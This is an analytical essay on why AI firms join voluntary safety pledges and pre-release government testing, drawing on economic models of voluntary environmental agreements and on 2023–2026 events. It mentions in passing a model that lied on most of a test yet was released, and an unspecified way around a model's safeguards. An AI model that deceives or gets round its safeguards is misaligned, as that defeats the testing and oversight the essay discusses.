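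Paying only the two reluctant firms would be cheaper, at a little over 0.7 each. But the other four would notice, and each would have a reason to drop out and wait for an offer, or to exaggerate its doubts before joining. The sponsor can't easily tell a firm that needs the money from one that is only acting reluctant, because it doesn't know the firms' costs.

The same doubt applies to the EU code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before it existed, so signing may have changed little about how they handle dangerous models. The code seems to have been more burdensome for Meta, which turned down the benefits. Offering every firm the same reward tends to attract those that find the commitment easiest.

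Some firms may take the reward and do almost nothing. Brau and Carraro cite research on a US climate program for electric utilities in which some participants achieved substantial results and others offered only "symbolic cooperation". They recommend requiring a minimum effort from every signatory. In their model, such a minimum can raise the firms' profits because it leads competitors to cut production as a cartel would. That would leave buyers of AI services worse off, so a sponsor would do better to require a completed test than a promise to release fewer models.

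## Holding firms to a pledge: threatened regulation, monitoring and penalties

A government can also encourage firms to join a pledge without paying them, by threatening to pass a law unless enough of them join. Avoiding the law is then a threshold public good, as in the lawmakers example.

Suppose a strict law would cost each of six firms 10, and the firms put its chance of passing at 0.6. If at least four firms test their models, that chance falls to 0.1, and each firm saves an expected (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5. Testing costs a firm 1, or one-fifth of the benefit, so this is the threshold game with c = 0.2. In that game, firms that cannot coordinate reach the threshold at most 91 percent of the time.

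### Why a few firms may do the work for the rest

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, worked out which firms take part when a whole industry faces such a threat. They cite German energy companies, which made voluntary agreements under the threat of a carbon tax. In their model, a regulator wants an industry to cut its pollution to a set total. If the firms reach that total voluntarily, the regulator imposes no tax. Otherwise, it taxes every unit of pollution at a rate high enough to reach the total.

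Their first example has two firms, each earning 100 − (10 − e)², where e is the firm's pollution. Without any policy, each pollutes 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants to limit total pollution to 16 units. A tax of 4 per unit would lead each firm to cut to 8 units, which would cost it 4 in lost profit and 32 in tax. If only one firm takes part in the voluntary scheme, it has to cut to 6 units because the other still pollutes 10.

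| Firms that take part | Profit of a participant | Profit of a firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 64 |
| 1 | 84 | 100 |
| 2 | 96 | – |

In equilibrium, one firm takes part. It earns 20 more than it would under the tax, so it has no reason to leave. The other firm stays out because it would lose 4 by joining.

With more firms, the group that takes part is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as under the tax. Dawson and Segerson proved that such a group always exists. If six firms with the same profits had to cut their pollution to 48 units in total, two would make all the cuts, each going from 10 units to 4. Those two would each earn 64, the same as under the tax, and the other four would each earn 100. A stricter target requires more participants. If the six had to halve their pollution, four would take part.

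The industry prefers this arrangement to the tax because firms make no tax payments. The six firms earn 528 in total under the voluntary scheme and 384 under the tax. But cutting pollution costs them 72 when two firms make all the cuts and 24 when all six share the cuts equally. Tax payments only move money from firms to the government, so the cost to society is the cost of the cuts. Dawson and Segerson therefore conclude that the voluntary approach does not minimize cost, even though every firm is at least as well off under it as under the tax.

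Firms tolerate free-riders in this model because the tax would cost them more than their fair share of the cuts. If the regulator instead threatened to order each of the six firms to cut to 8 units, a firm would earn 96 under the order and would never do more than its share to avoid it. The voluntary scheme would then work only if all six took part, and they would gain nothing from it. Lawmakers who threaten AI firms with a much heavier burden than the pledge should therefore expect some to stay out. If they threaten to turn the pledge into law, they should expect either full participation or none.

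Two firms can cut pollution on behalf of six, but two AI firms cannot test the other four's AI models. The pollution model therefore applies better to sharing the cost of outside evaluators than to the testing itself.

Dawson and Segerson also assume that the cuts have little effect on prices and market shares. Brau and Carraro studied a few firms that compete in one market, where a firm with higher costs loses sales to its rivals. In their model, voluntary effort reduces the costs that firms expect from regulation. If K firms sign and each makes an effort e, a signatory's cost per unit of output falls by (K − δ)e, where δ is the extra burden of taking part. An outsider's cost falls by βKe, where β is the share of the benefit that outsiders receive. Signatories have lower costs than outsiders only if

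K > δ / (1 − β)

If δ = 0.5 and outsiders receive 80 percent of the benefit, three signatories are enough, but at 90 percent all six firms must sign. If outsiders receive the whole benefit, signatories always have higher costs than outsiders, so they lose sales as well as paying for the effort, and no firm signs.

An industry-wide target changes this result, because a firm that leaves the smallest workable group triggers the threatened law. Brau and Carraro found that some firms then sign even if outsiders receive the full benefit. If outsiders receive less than the full benefit, a modest target still leaves some firms out, but a demanding one can get the whole industry to sign. They knew of no agreement among firms that used a minimum participation clause instead.

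### A threat that firms believe and dislike

McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) report in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that, in earlier models, voluntary approaches were most likely to meet their targets when firms faced a strong threat of costly regulation, and that the limited evidence largely supports this.

The threat has little effect if firms doubt that the law will pass. If the six firms put its chance at only 0.2, and testing by four of them would reduce that to 0.1, each would save an expected 1, which is no more than the cost of testing, so none gains by taking part. AI firms in the United States have had reason for such doubts. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks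 or independent checks.

The threat of regulation also does not work on a firm that wants the law. Some AI executives ask for regulation, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A firm that already takes precautions may lose little from a law and benefit when it binds rivals. Suppose the law would leave one of the six firms 2 better off. If three others were testing, this firm would lose 1 by becoming the fourth. Joining them would also lower the law's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.1, a further expected loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The firm would do better to let the pledge fail, unless it had other reasons to test.

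Lawmakers also need to be able to renew the threat of regulation. If they drop a bill once four firms have signed and would need years to revive it, the firms can then skip the tests.

### Who pays for the checks

McEvoy and Stranlund point out that "self-enforcing" is misleading here, because it means only that no member gains by leaving. A member may still gain by staying in and secretly breaking the rules. They therefore added an enforcer to Dawson and Segerson's model. Members pay it in advance to audit some of them at random and fine those that pollute more than they agreed to.

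Their formulas give the following results for the six firms that must cut their pollution to 48 units, if an audit costs 16 and the fine is 16 for each excess unit:

| Members | Cut by each member | Chance of an audit needed to deter cheating | Payment by each member | Profit of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 75% | 12 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 76 |
| 4 | 3 | 38% | 6 | 85 |
| 6 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 92 |

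Two members are no longer enough, because each would earn 52, less than the 64 it would earn under the tax, so the stable group now has three members. Paying for enforcement increases participation, since it takes more members to make the agreement worthwhile. A larger group also needs fewer audits per firm, because each member makes a smaller cut and has less to gain by cheating.

Expensive enforcement can also prevent an agreement. If an audit cost 160, each firm would earn only 56 even if all six joined, and they would all prefer the tax. McEvoy and Stranlund found that an agreement can form only if each firm would avoid at least as much in tax as it pays the enforcer when all firms join.

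If the government pays for the checks, two members are again enough and four firms free-ride. McEvoy and Stranlund conclude that the tax is then always more efficient than a voluntary agreement. The agreement can be more efficient only if its members pay for enforcement and their enforcer is much better than the government at catching or punishing violators.

For a testing pledge, this is a reason to collect the auditors' fees from the signatories, provided that audits cost little compared with the law the firms want to avoid. The firms would have to pay before testing begins, because a firm that has already cheated has no reason to fund the audit that would expose it.

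### Programs that did not punish free-riders

In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started WasteWise, a voluntary program to reduce solid waste. Members set their own goals and agreed to report their progress each year. Joining was free, the EPA offered technical help, and members could advertise their membership whether or not they reported. About 20 percent of members reported in 1999, according to *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005). The EPA had not expelled any member for failing to report.

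To find out who reported, Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 members and received 106 replies. Organizations were more likely to report if they had joined to improve their relations with the EPA and to learn about reducing waste, or if their chief executive or president supported the program. They were less likely to report if they had joined because the program was free. The EPA could see who reported, but local communities mostly could not. Members that had joined to impress the public were no more likely to report than others.

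Members that joined in 1999 reported less than those that joined in 1994. Delmas and Keller suggest that newcomers had learned that the EPA did not punish anyone. But the survey began in December 1999, so some of those that joined that year may not have had time to report. The results for members that joined between 1995 and 1998 show no clear decline. The sample also overrepresents organizations that reported, which made up 60 percent of the replies. An organization that failed to report may still have reduced its waste.

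Delmas and Keller recommend publishing the names of members that comply and tying the private benefits of membership to compliance. Under such a rule, an AI firm could advertise a testing pledge only after completing the test.

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, an environmental and safety program, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using US records of toxic releases from chemical plants. They found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical firms, and may have reduced it more slowly. They concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties.

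These cases are a warning for AI pledges, though the comparison is imperfect. Most of WasteWise's hundreds of members were obscure, while journalists and rivals watch every release by a leading AI company. Responsible Care is a closer match because one company's disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation.

### How far AI firms have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides the most detailed record of whether AI firms keep their pledges. It scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the US government, most of them in 2023. The average score was 52 percent overall but 17 percent for securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security.

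The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

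A zero therefore means the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Companies also have good reason to keep their security measures secret, so the 17 percent probably understates what they do.

Some other scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed what the companies did, because they might have taken the same steps without it.

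The study also found large differences between companies:

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Average of the first seven companies to sign | 69% |
| Average of the eight that signed two months later | Below 45% |

The later signatories may have cared less about the commitments, or the commitments may have suited them less well. For example, a promise to protect the weights of powerful models hardly applies to a company that mostly uses other firms' models. The researchers recommend that future commitments target particular kinds of companies, state what evidence would show compliance, and require companies to publish it.

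A more recent assessment, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, graded nine AI companies on their safety practices in general. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven experts judged them in six areas, using public data and information from the companies. No company received an A in any area. A Korean newspaper article by 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

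These grades depend on the experts' judgment. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their scores. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models.

The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). 민 reports that the four had weakened or dropped the danger levels at which they had promised to stop development. The institute feared that this would push other companies to lower their standards too. Such changes also make compliance harder to interpret, because a weakened promise is easier to keep.

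Companies have also interpreted their promises in their own favor. Gallagher describes several cases from the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. xAI's policy barred releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released a model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model without safeguards that critics thought its policy required, and responded that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

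Google's policy called for new evaluations after any material increase in performance. That same month, it released an updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had done more. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and they dispute some of its conclusions. But each company decided what its own promise meant, and no outside body could overrule it before the release. More precise wording would have helped in OpenAI's case but not in xAI's, where the number was clear but the company decided which models it covered.

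### Punishing only those who promised

A government could avoid such disputes by punishing all risky development, even by firms that had not promised to avoid it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, argue that this can do more harm than good. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed s, but has a probability d of losing everything it has won in a disaster. Two developers that finish together share the prize, while an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes all of it.

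Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner than two safe ones, so if the prize is large, their expected winnings per unit of time are s(1 − d) times as high. The pair is therefore better off racing whenever d is below 1 − 1/s. But developers copy whichever approach earns more, and this leads them to race whenever d is below 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half a prize and nothing. If s = 1.5, the results are:

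| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers | What they do without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Racing | Race |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Race |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Take precautions |

A penalty is warranted only in the middle row. Penalizing all unsafe development would help there, but in the top row it would discourage racing that leaves both developers better off. A regulator may not know which row applies until people have used the technology widely.

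Han and colleagues therefore let the developers agree in advance to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and the penalty, a loss of speed, applies only to a developer that accepts and then cuts corners. In simulations, when the risk was low, developers mostly refused the agreement and raced. Across much of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers accepted it, kept it and punished cheats, but raced against anyone who refused. This stopped a rival from refusing the agreement and then taking the whole prize from a careful developer. Some cheating persisted when punishing a cheat slowed both developers equally. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty.

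Punishing only broken commitments works better in this model than punishing all risk-taking because developers use what they know about the risk when they decide whether to commit. However, the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses. A 30 percent chance of disaster is worth taking in the model because a disaster destroys only the winner's prize. If an accident also hurt the public, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and exempting firms that refused to commit could leave the most dangerous ones unpunished.

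The number of firms that must commit also affects how well penalties work. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated 10,000 players on a grid. In groups of five, each player could contribute 1 to a fund that grew by a set factor before the group shared it equally. Players could first commit to contributing, but the commitment took effect only if enough of the five made it. Players tended to copy neighbors who earned more.

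Penalties for breaking the commitment worked best when they were strong and at least four of the five players had to commit. If the group needed only a few commitments, free-riders mostly refused to commit, so the penalties did not apply to them. If it needed nearly everyone, free-riders tended to commit and then break the commitment, which made them subject to the penalties. Weak penalties sustained some cooperation most easily when three or four players had to commit. Rewards for players who kept their commitment worked about equally well however many had to commit.

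A pledge that needs all six leading labs could therefore rely on penalties, while one that needs only two or three might do better with rewards, if somebody else pays for them. But the simulated players copied their neighbors and did not plan ahead, whereas AI labs all compete with one another and would consider the penalties before signing.

### Broken promises in US law

AI firms already face some penalties for breaking public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could bring a similar case against an AI firm that told customers an outside body tested all its models and then sold an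 untested one.

The FTC would find it harder to act against a firm that changed its policy openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A plan is not deceptive just because the firm later abandons it. It may be deceptive if the firm never meant to carry it out or kept advertising it after abandoning it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. For a first violation, it often obtains an order against the practice instead of a fine, but it can seek fines if the firm breaks the order. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often customers, can enforce.

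California's SB 53 applies more directly to companies' safety frameworks. But Gallagher gives its maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, at a time when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour. The fine alone would not deter Anthropic from skipping a test that delayed a release by weeks.

A law of this kind also gives firms a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose detailed commitments remained voluntary. A joint pledge could limit this problem by setting the same terms for every signatory, including which models it covers, who tests them and what counts as a completed test. Firms could still refuse to sign, but those that signed could not choose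 a weaker promise.

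## Pre-deployment testing pledges: who joined and what the models say about them

None of the testing pledges AI firms have made since 2023 publicly settles all of these terms. But the pledges have become more specific, and since 2024 some have let a government body examine models before release.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the aim was to ensure that their AI products are safe before release. Each company promised to test new models, and to have independent experts test them, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The promise applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. It named no testers,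 set no standard for passing and carried no penalty, and it was to lapse once a law covered the same issues. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk had founded months before the first announcement, is not among the 16.

Sixteen companies, many of which had joined in the first set of promises, made a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it, state in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable, and hold the model back if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so a firm could sign without letting outsiders evaluate its models. This time the promises included a deadline, which required each company to publish its safety framework before a summit in France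 in February 2025, but again there was no penalty. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the 16, and four companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. About a year after the deadline, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 had apparently not published one.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to send both firms feedback on possible safety improvements, according to that month's press release, quoted on longform.social. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

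Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements 20 months after the first two. NIST announced them on May 5, 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which mentions no deadline, penalty or minimum number of participants. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major US frontier lab now took part. Seven weeks later, in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, Stanciuc (2026) described Meta as the only holdout among major US developers. Both can be right if Tom's Hardware did not count Meta as a frontier lab.

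### The August framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. He had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order left the details to a later framework, which the White House finished at the start of August.

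That framework is narrower than the CAISI agreements. It measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), whereas CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. According to Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*, the government classified the benchmarks and the relevant scores, so the public cannot tell which models the framework covers.

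There is no list of participants. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to announce that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four measures:

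- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay within their instructions
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord is not legally enforceable. It sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or which standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

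The accord had no deadlines until the signatories agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with administration officials, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

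Signing the accord does not commit a firm to government testing. The auditor assesses whether the company's safeguards work and may do so long after a model's release. A signatory could meet every deadline and still release a model in February that nobody outside the company had tested.

### Who is on which list

The table covers the eight US companies that appear most often in these pledges.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | CAISI testing agreement | White House accord, 2026 |
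|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Since 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Since 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Since May 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Since May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Since May 2026 | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | None announced | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | None announced | No |

Microsoft and Meta have opposite entries in the last two columns. Microsoft lets CAISI test its models, and it announced a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Its chief executive attended the lunch where the others signed the accord, but Microsoft did not sign. Its testing agreements show that the reason was not a general refusal of outside testing.

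Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports recounted in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Some of Politico's sources said that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials also helped shape the text. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that three months earlier, Meta had been under pressure to accept government testing and hoped to sign an agreement soon. The White House also invited Meta to the August talks on the testing framework. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia appear to have announced no agreements with CAISI by early December. Firms need not disclose taking part in the August framework, so any of the three could have submitted a model without the public knowing.

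No Chinese developer appears to have agreed to testing by CAISI, but some have made other safety commitments. Three joined the Seoul commitments, and 17, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed commitments from a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. The alliance's commitments include probing models for safety flaws. Chinese law also requires a security assessment before many chatbots can open to the public, though the assessment concentrates on the chatbots' output.

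### What a CAISI evaluation involves

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers give the evaluators access before release, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none, because refusals would hide what the model can do and a criminal who got around the safeguards would not face those refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI may continue to test the model after its release.

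NIST's announcement mentions no fee. The main burdens on a firm are staff time, the risk that someone steals or leaks a model without safeguards, and any delay to the release. The delay depends on when testing starts. If a firm gives 30 days of access, the longest period requested under the June order, and the model was otherwise ready to sell, the release is delayed by 30 days. The delay is only nine days if the firm needed the first 21 for its own final checks anyway.

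In return, the firm learns about flaws that its own staff may have missed. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing helps the company understand whether its systems work as intended and stay ahead of criminal misuse. She was promoting the new agreement, so her statement is weak evidence of how much Microsoft values the tests.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

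A bad test result has no legal effect by itself. The June order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the government has other ways to stop a model, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval to release it (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos, according to Demir's *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department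 then sent a letter barring the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

The department relied on a 2018 export control law that it had never used this way, and experts doubted that the law applies to models that customers use remotely. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and maintained that the method exposed only minor flaws. WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic regained access after weeks of negotiation.

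OpenAI accepted a milder restriction two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offered the model only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI did not say that the model had failed a test. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

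reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that in July a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and told CNBC that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. That is true of the testing agreements on paper, but a developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's model has reason to treat an official request as more than advice.

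The Fable case also makes testing less valuable to firms. If the person close to Anthropic is right, the company tested its model, got approval and lost the product three days after launch. Anthropic complained that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said it would support a power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported.

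### No minimum number, and no pivotal firm

The CAISI agreements are separate deals between the government and individual developers, with no known participation threshold. The first two operated for 20 months before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined. A minimum of three or more developers would have prevented them from taking effect during that time. The accord likewise started with six signatories, without Microsoft or Amazon. Zuckerberg described it as a start that "the whole industry could come to".

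Without such a clause, no firm can be pivotal in bringing an agreement into force. A firm could still be pivotal if the government would impose mandatory testing unless enough developers volunteered. There is some evidence of such a threat. Tom's Hardware noted that the three new agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. Officials were concerned about Mythos, which Anthropic had described as unusually good at finding software flaws.

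The firms could hardly have negotiated the agreements in a day, so the press reports cannot have caused them, but the firms may have heard of the plan earlier. If so, the sequence fits the threshold game, because enough firms volunteered and the June order made testing voluntary. It fits equally well with Trump disliking mandatory rules whatever the firms did. In either case, Meta was not pivotal, because the order made testing voluntary even though Meta had no agreement when Trump signed it.

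The threat also explains little about OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two firms to join, because they signed almost two years before the reports of May 2026. They had other legal pressures to consider in 2024, since a 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests. Anthropic now supports a legal power to block models, so it might not see a well-designed mandatory review as a punishment.

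The threat of a law motivates firms most when they can avert it by testing. In the earlier example, a test cost a firm 1, the law would cost each firm 10, and testing by four of the six firms lowered the chance of the law from 0.6 to 0.1. Suppose instead that the government often acts against firms that have taken part, so that testing lowers the chance only to 0.55. Each firm then saves an expected 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of a test, so none gains by testing. The order against Anthropic may have discouraged other developers from testing, or it may have encouraged them by showing that the government would go further against a firm that refused to cooperate.

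The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which looks like a threat of regulation. Six firms signed and others at the same lunch did not, much as some firms in Dawson and Segerson's model meet the target and the rest free-ride. In that model, however, firms escape a threatened tax by meeting the target, whereas lawmakers could turn the accord's steps into law even if the companies complied perfectly.

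### Whether rivals' participation makes joining worthwhile

Participation in CAISI testing rose from two developers to five, and the government then focused on Meta. A tipping model would produce this pattern if a firm's loss from staying out grew as more firms joined.

The dates give reason to doubt that firms joined because their rivals had. Three developers announced their agreements on the same day, after 20 months in which nobody had followed OpenAI and Anthropic. If they had been following one another, they would probably have joined more gradually. A single cause that affected all three at once, such as the alarm over Mythos or a new push by the administration, explains the timing better. If being the last holdout is a disadvantage, Meta seems to have put up with it for months, unless it joined without announcing it.

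Customers could also create a tipping point by demanding CAISI testing, but nobody has published figures on whether they do. Firms do not have to disclose whether they took part in the August framework, so customers often could not tell which firms to reward.

### Refunds and rewards

These agreements have no refund because they don't depend on reaching a participation threshold. If Google had never joined, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have recovered the time they had spent on testing. But they could have declined to submit their next model, which limits how much a participant can lose if rivals stay out. That may be why firms were willing to join without any guarantee about their rivals.

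No one has reported a cash side payment. Participants receive expert feedback, which is reserved for members, and perhaps a better relationship with the government.

Reports from the UK cast some doubt on how much the leading labs want such feedback. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said in September that the UK institute would reportedly not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. Weeks earlier, Altman had told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important. If the firms took part mainly for expert feedback, they should have wanted it from both countries. But they may have had reasons specific to those models, or the US government may have objected. A firm also learns less from a second evaluation than from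 the first if the two institutes run similar tests.

The effect of testing on a company's relationship with the government is harder to assess. Anthropic had one of the two oldest testing agreements, but the Pentagon still labeled it a supply chain risk in 2026 over its limits on military use. Testing did not win Anthropic general favor, though it may have helped in narrower ways, such as by giving the company contacts with the officials who later restored access to its models.

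### Two readings of the list of participants

Five of the main US developers have agreed to pre-deployment testing that each could have left to its rivals. One possible explanation is that private benefits and government pressure outweigh the incentive to free-ride. Another is that the firms joined because the agreements require very little of them, and that they have not carried out the more demanding parts.

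An example shows why the list of participants cannot settle the matter. Suppose a firm's own test lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth 0.3 to the firm. Preparing for the test costs it 0.2, and each week of delay costs another 0.2. Feedback and government goodwill are worth 1.5 to the firm in one case and 0.3 in the other.

| Weeks of delay | Gain from taking part if the reward is 1.5 | Gain if the reward is 0.3 |
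|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.2 |

When testing causes no delay, the firm takes part in both cases. An observer could tell whether the reward is large only if the delay were longer than two weeks. In the example, the reward is assumed to stay the same as the delay grows, but in practice a government that badly wants a test might press harder, which would make refusing worse for the firm.

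The limited launch of GPT-5.6 comes closest to such a trial. OpenAI accepted a delay it expected to last weeks, which suggests that the reward for accepting, or the penalty for refusing, was large. It also submitted its next major model, Astra. This supports the first reading, mainly its point about government pressure. OpenAI wrote that the arrangement should not become the long-term default, and it agreed to the delay while Anthropic's best models were offline. Nobody knows whether it would have waited as long without that example.

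The content of the pledges favors the second reading. The public terms don't require any firm to wait for test results or fix what the testers find. The accord's signatories had more than two months before they agreed on dates, and those dates are deadlines for hiring auditors, which costs much less than acting on an unfavorable audit. Scoring of the 2023 commitments showed a similar pattern, with especially little public evidence of progress on securing model weights. But much of that work is secret by nature, and firms that start with inexpensive steps may still take expensive ones later.

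The two readings predict different behavior if tests begin to delay releases regularly. If the rewards are large, firms should keep submitting their strongest models early, fix the faults that testers find, and focus on lobbying for faster tests. Participation would then depend on whether the government kept pressing them, and firms that now seem committed could drop out under a new administration with less interest in testing.

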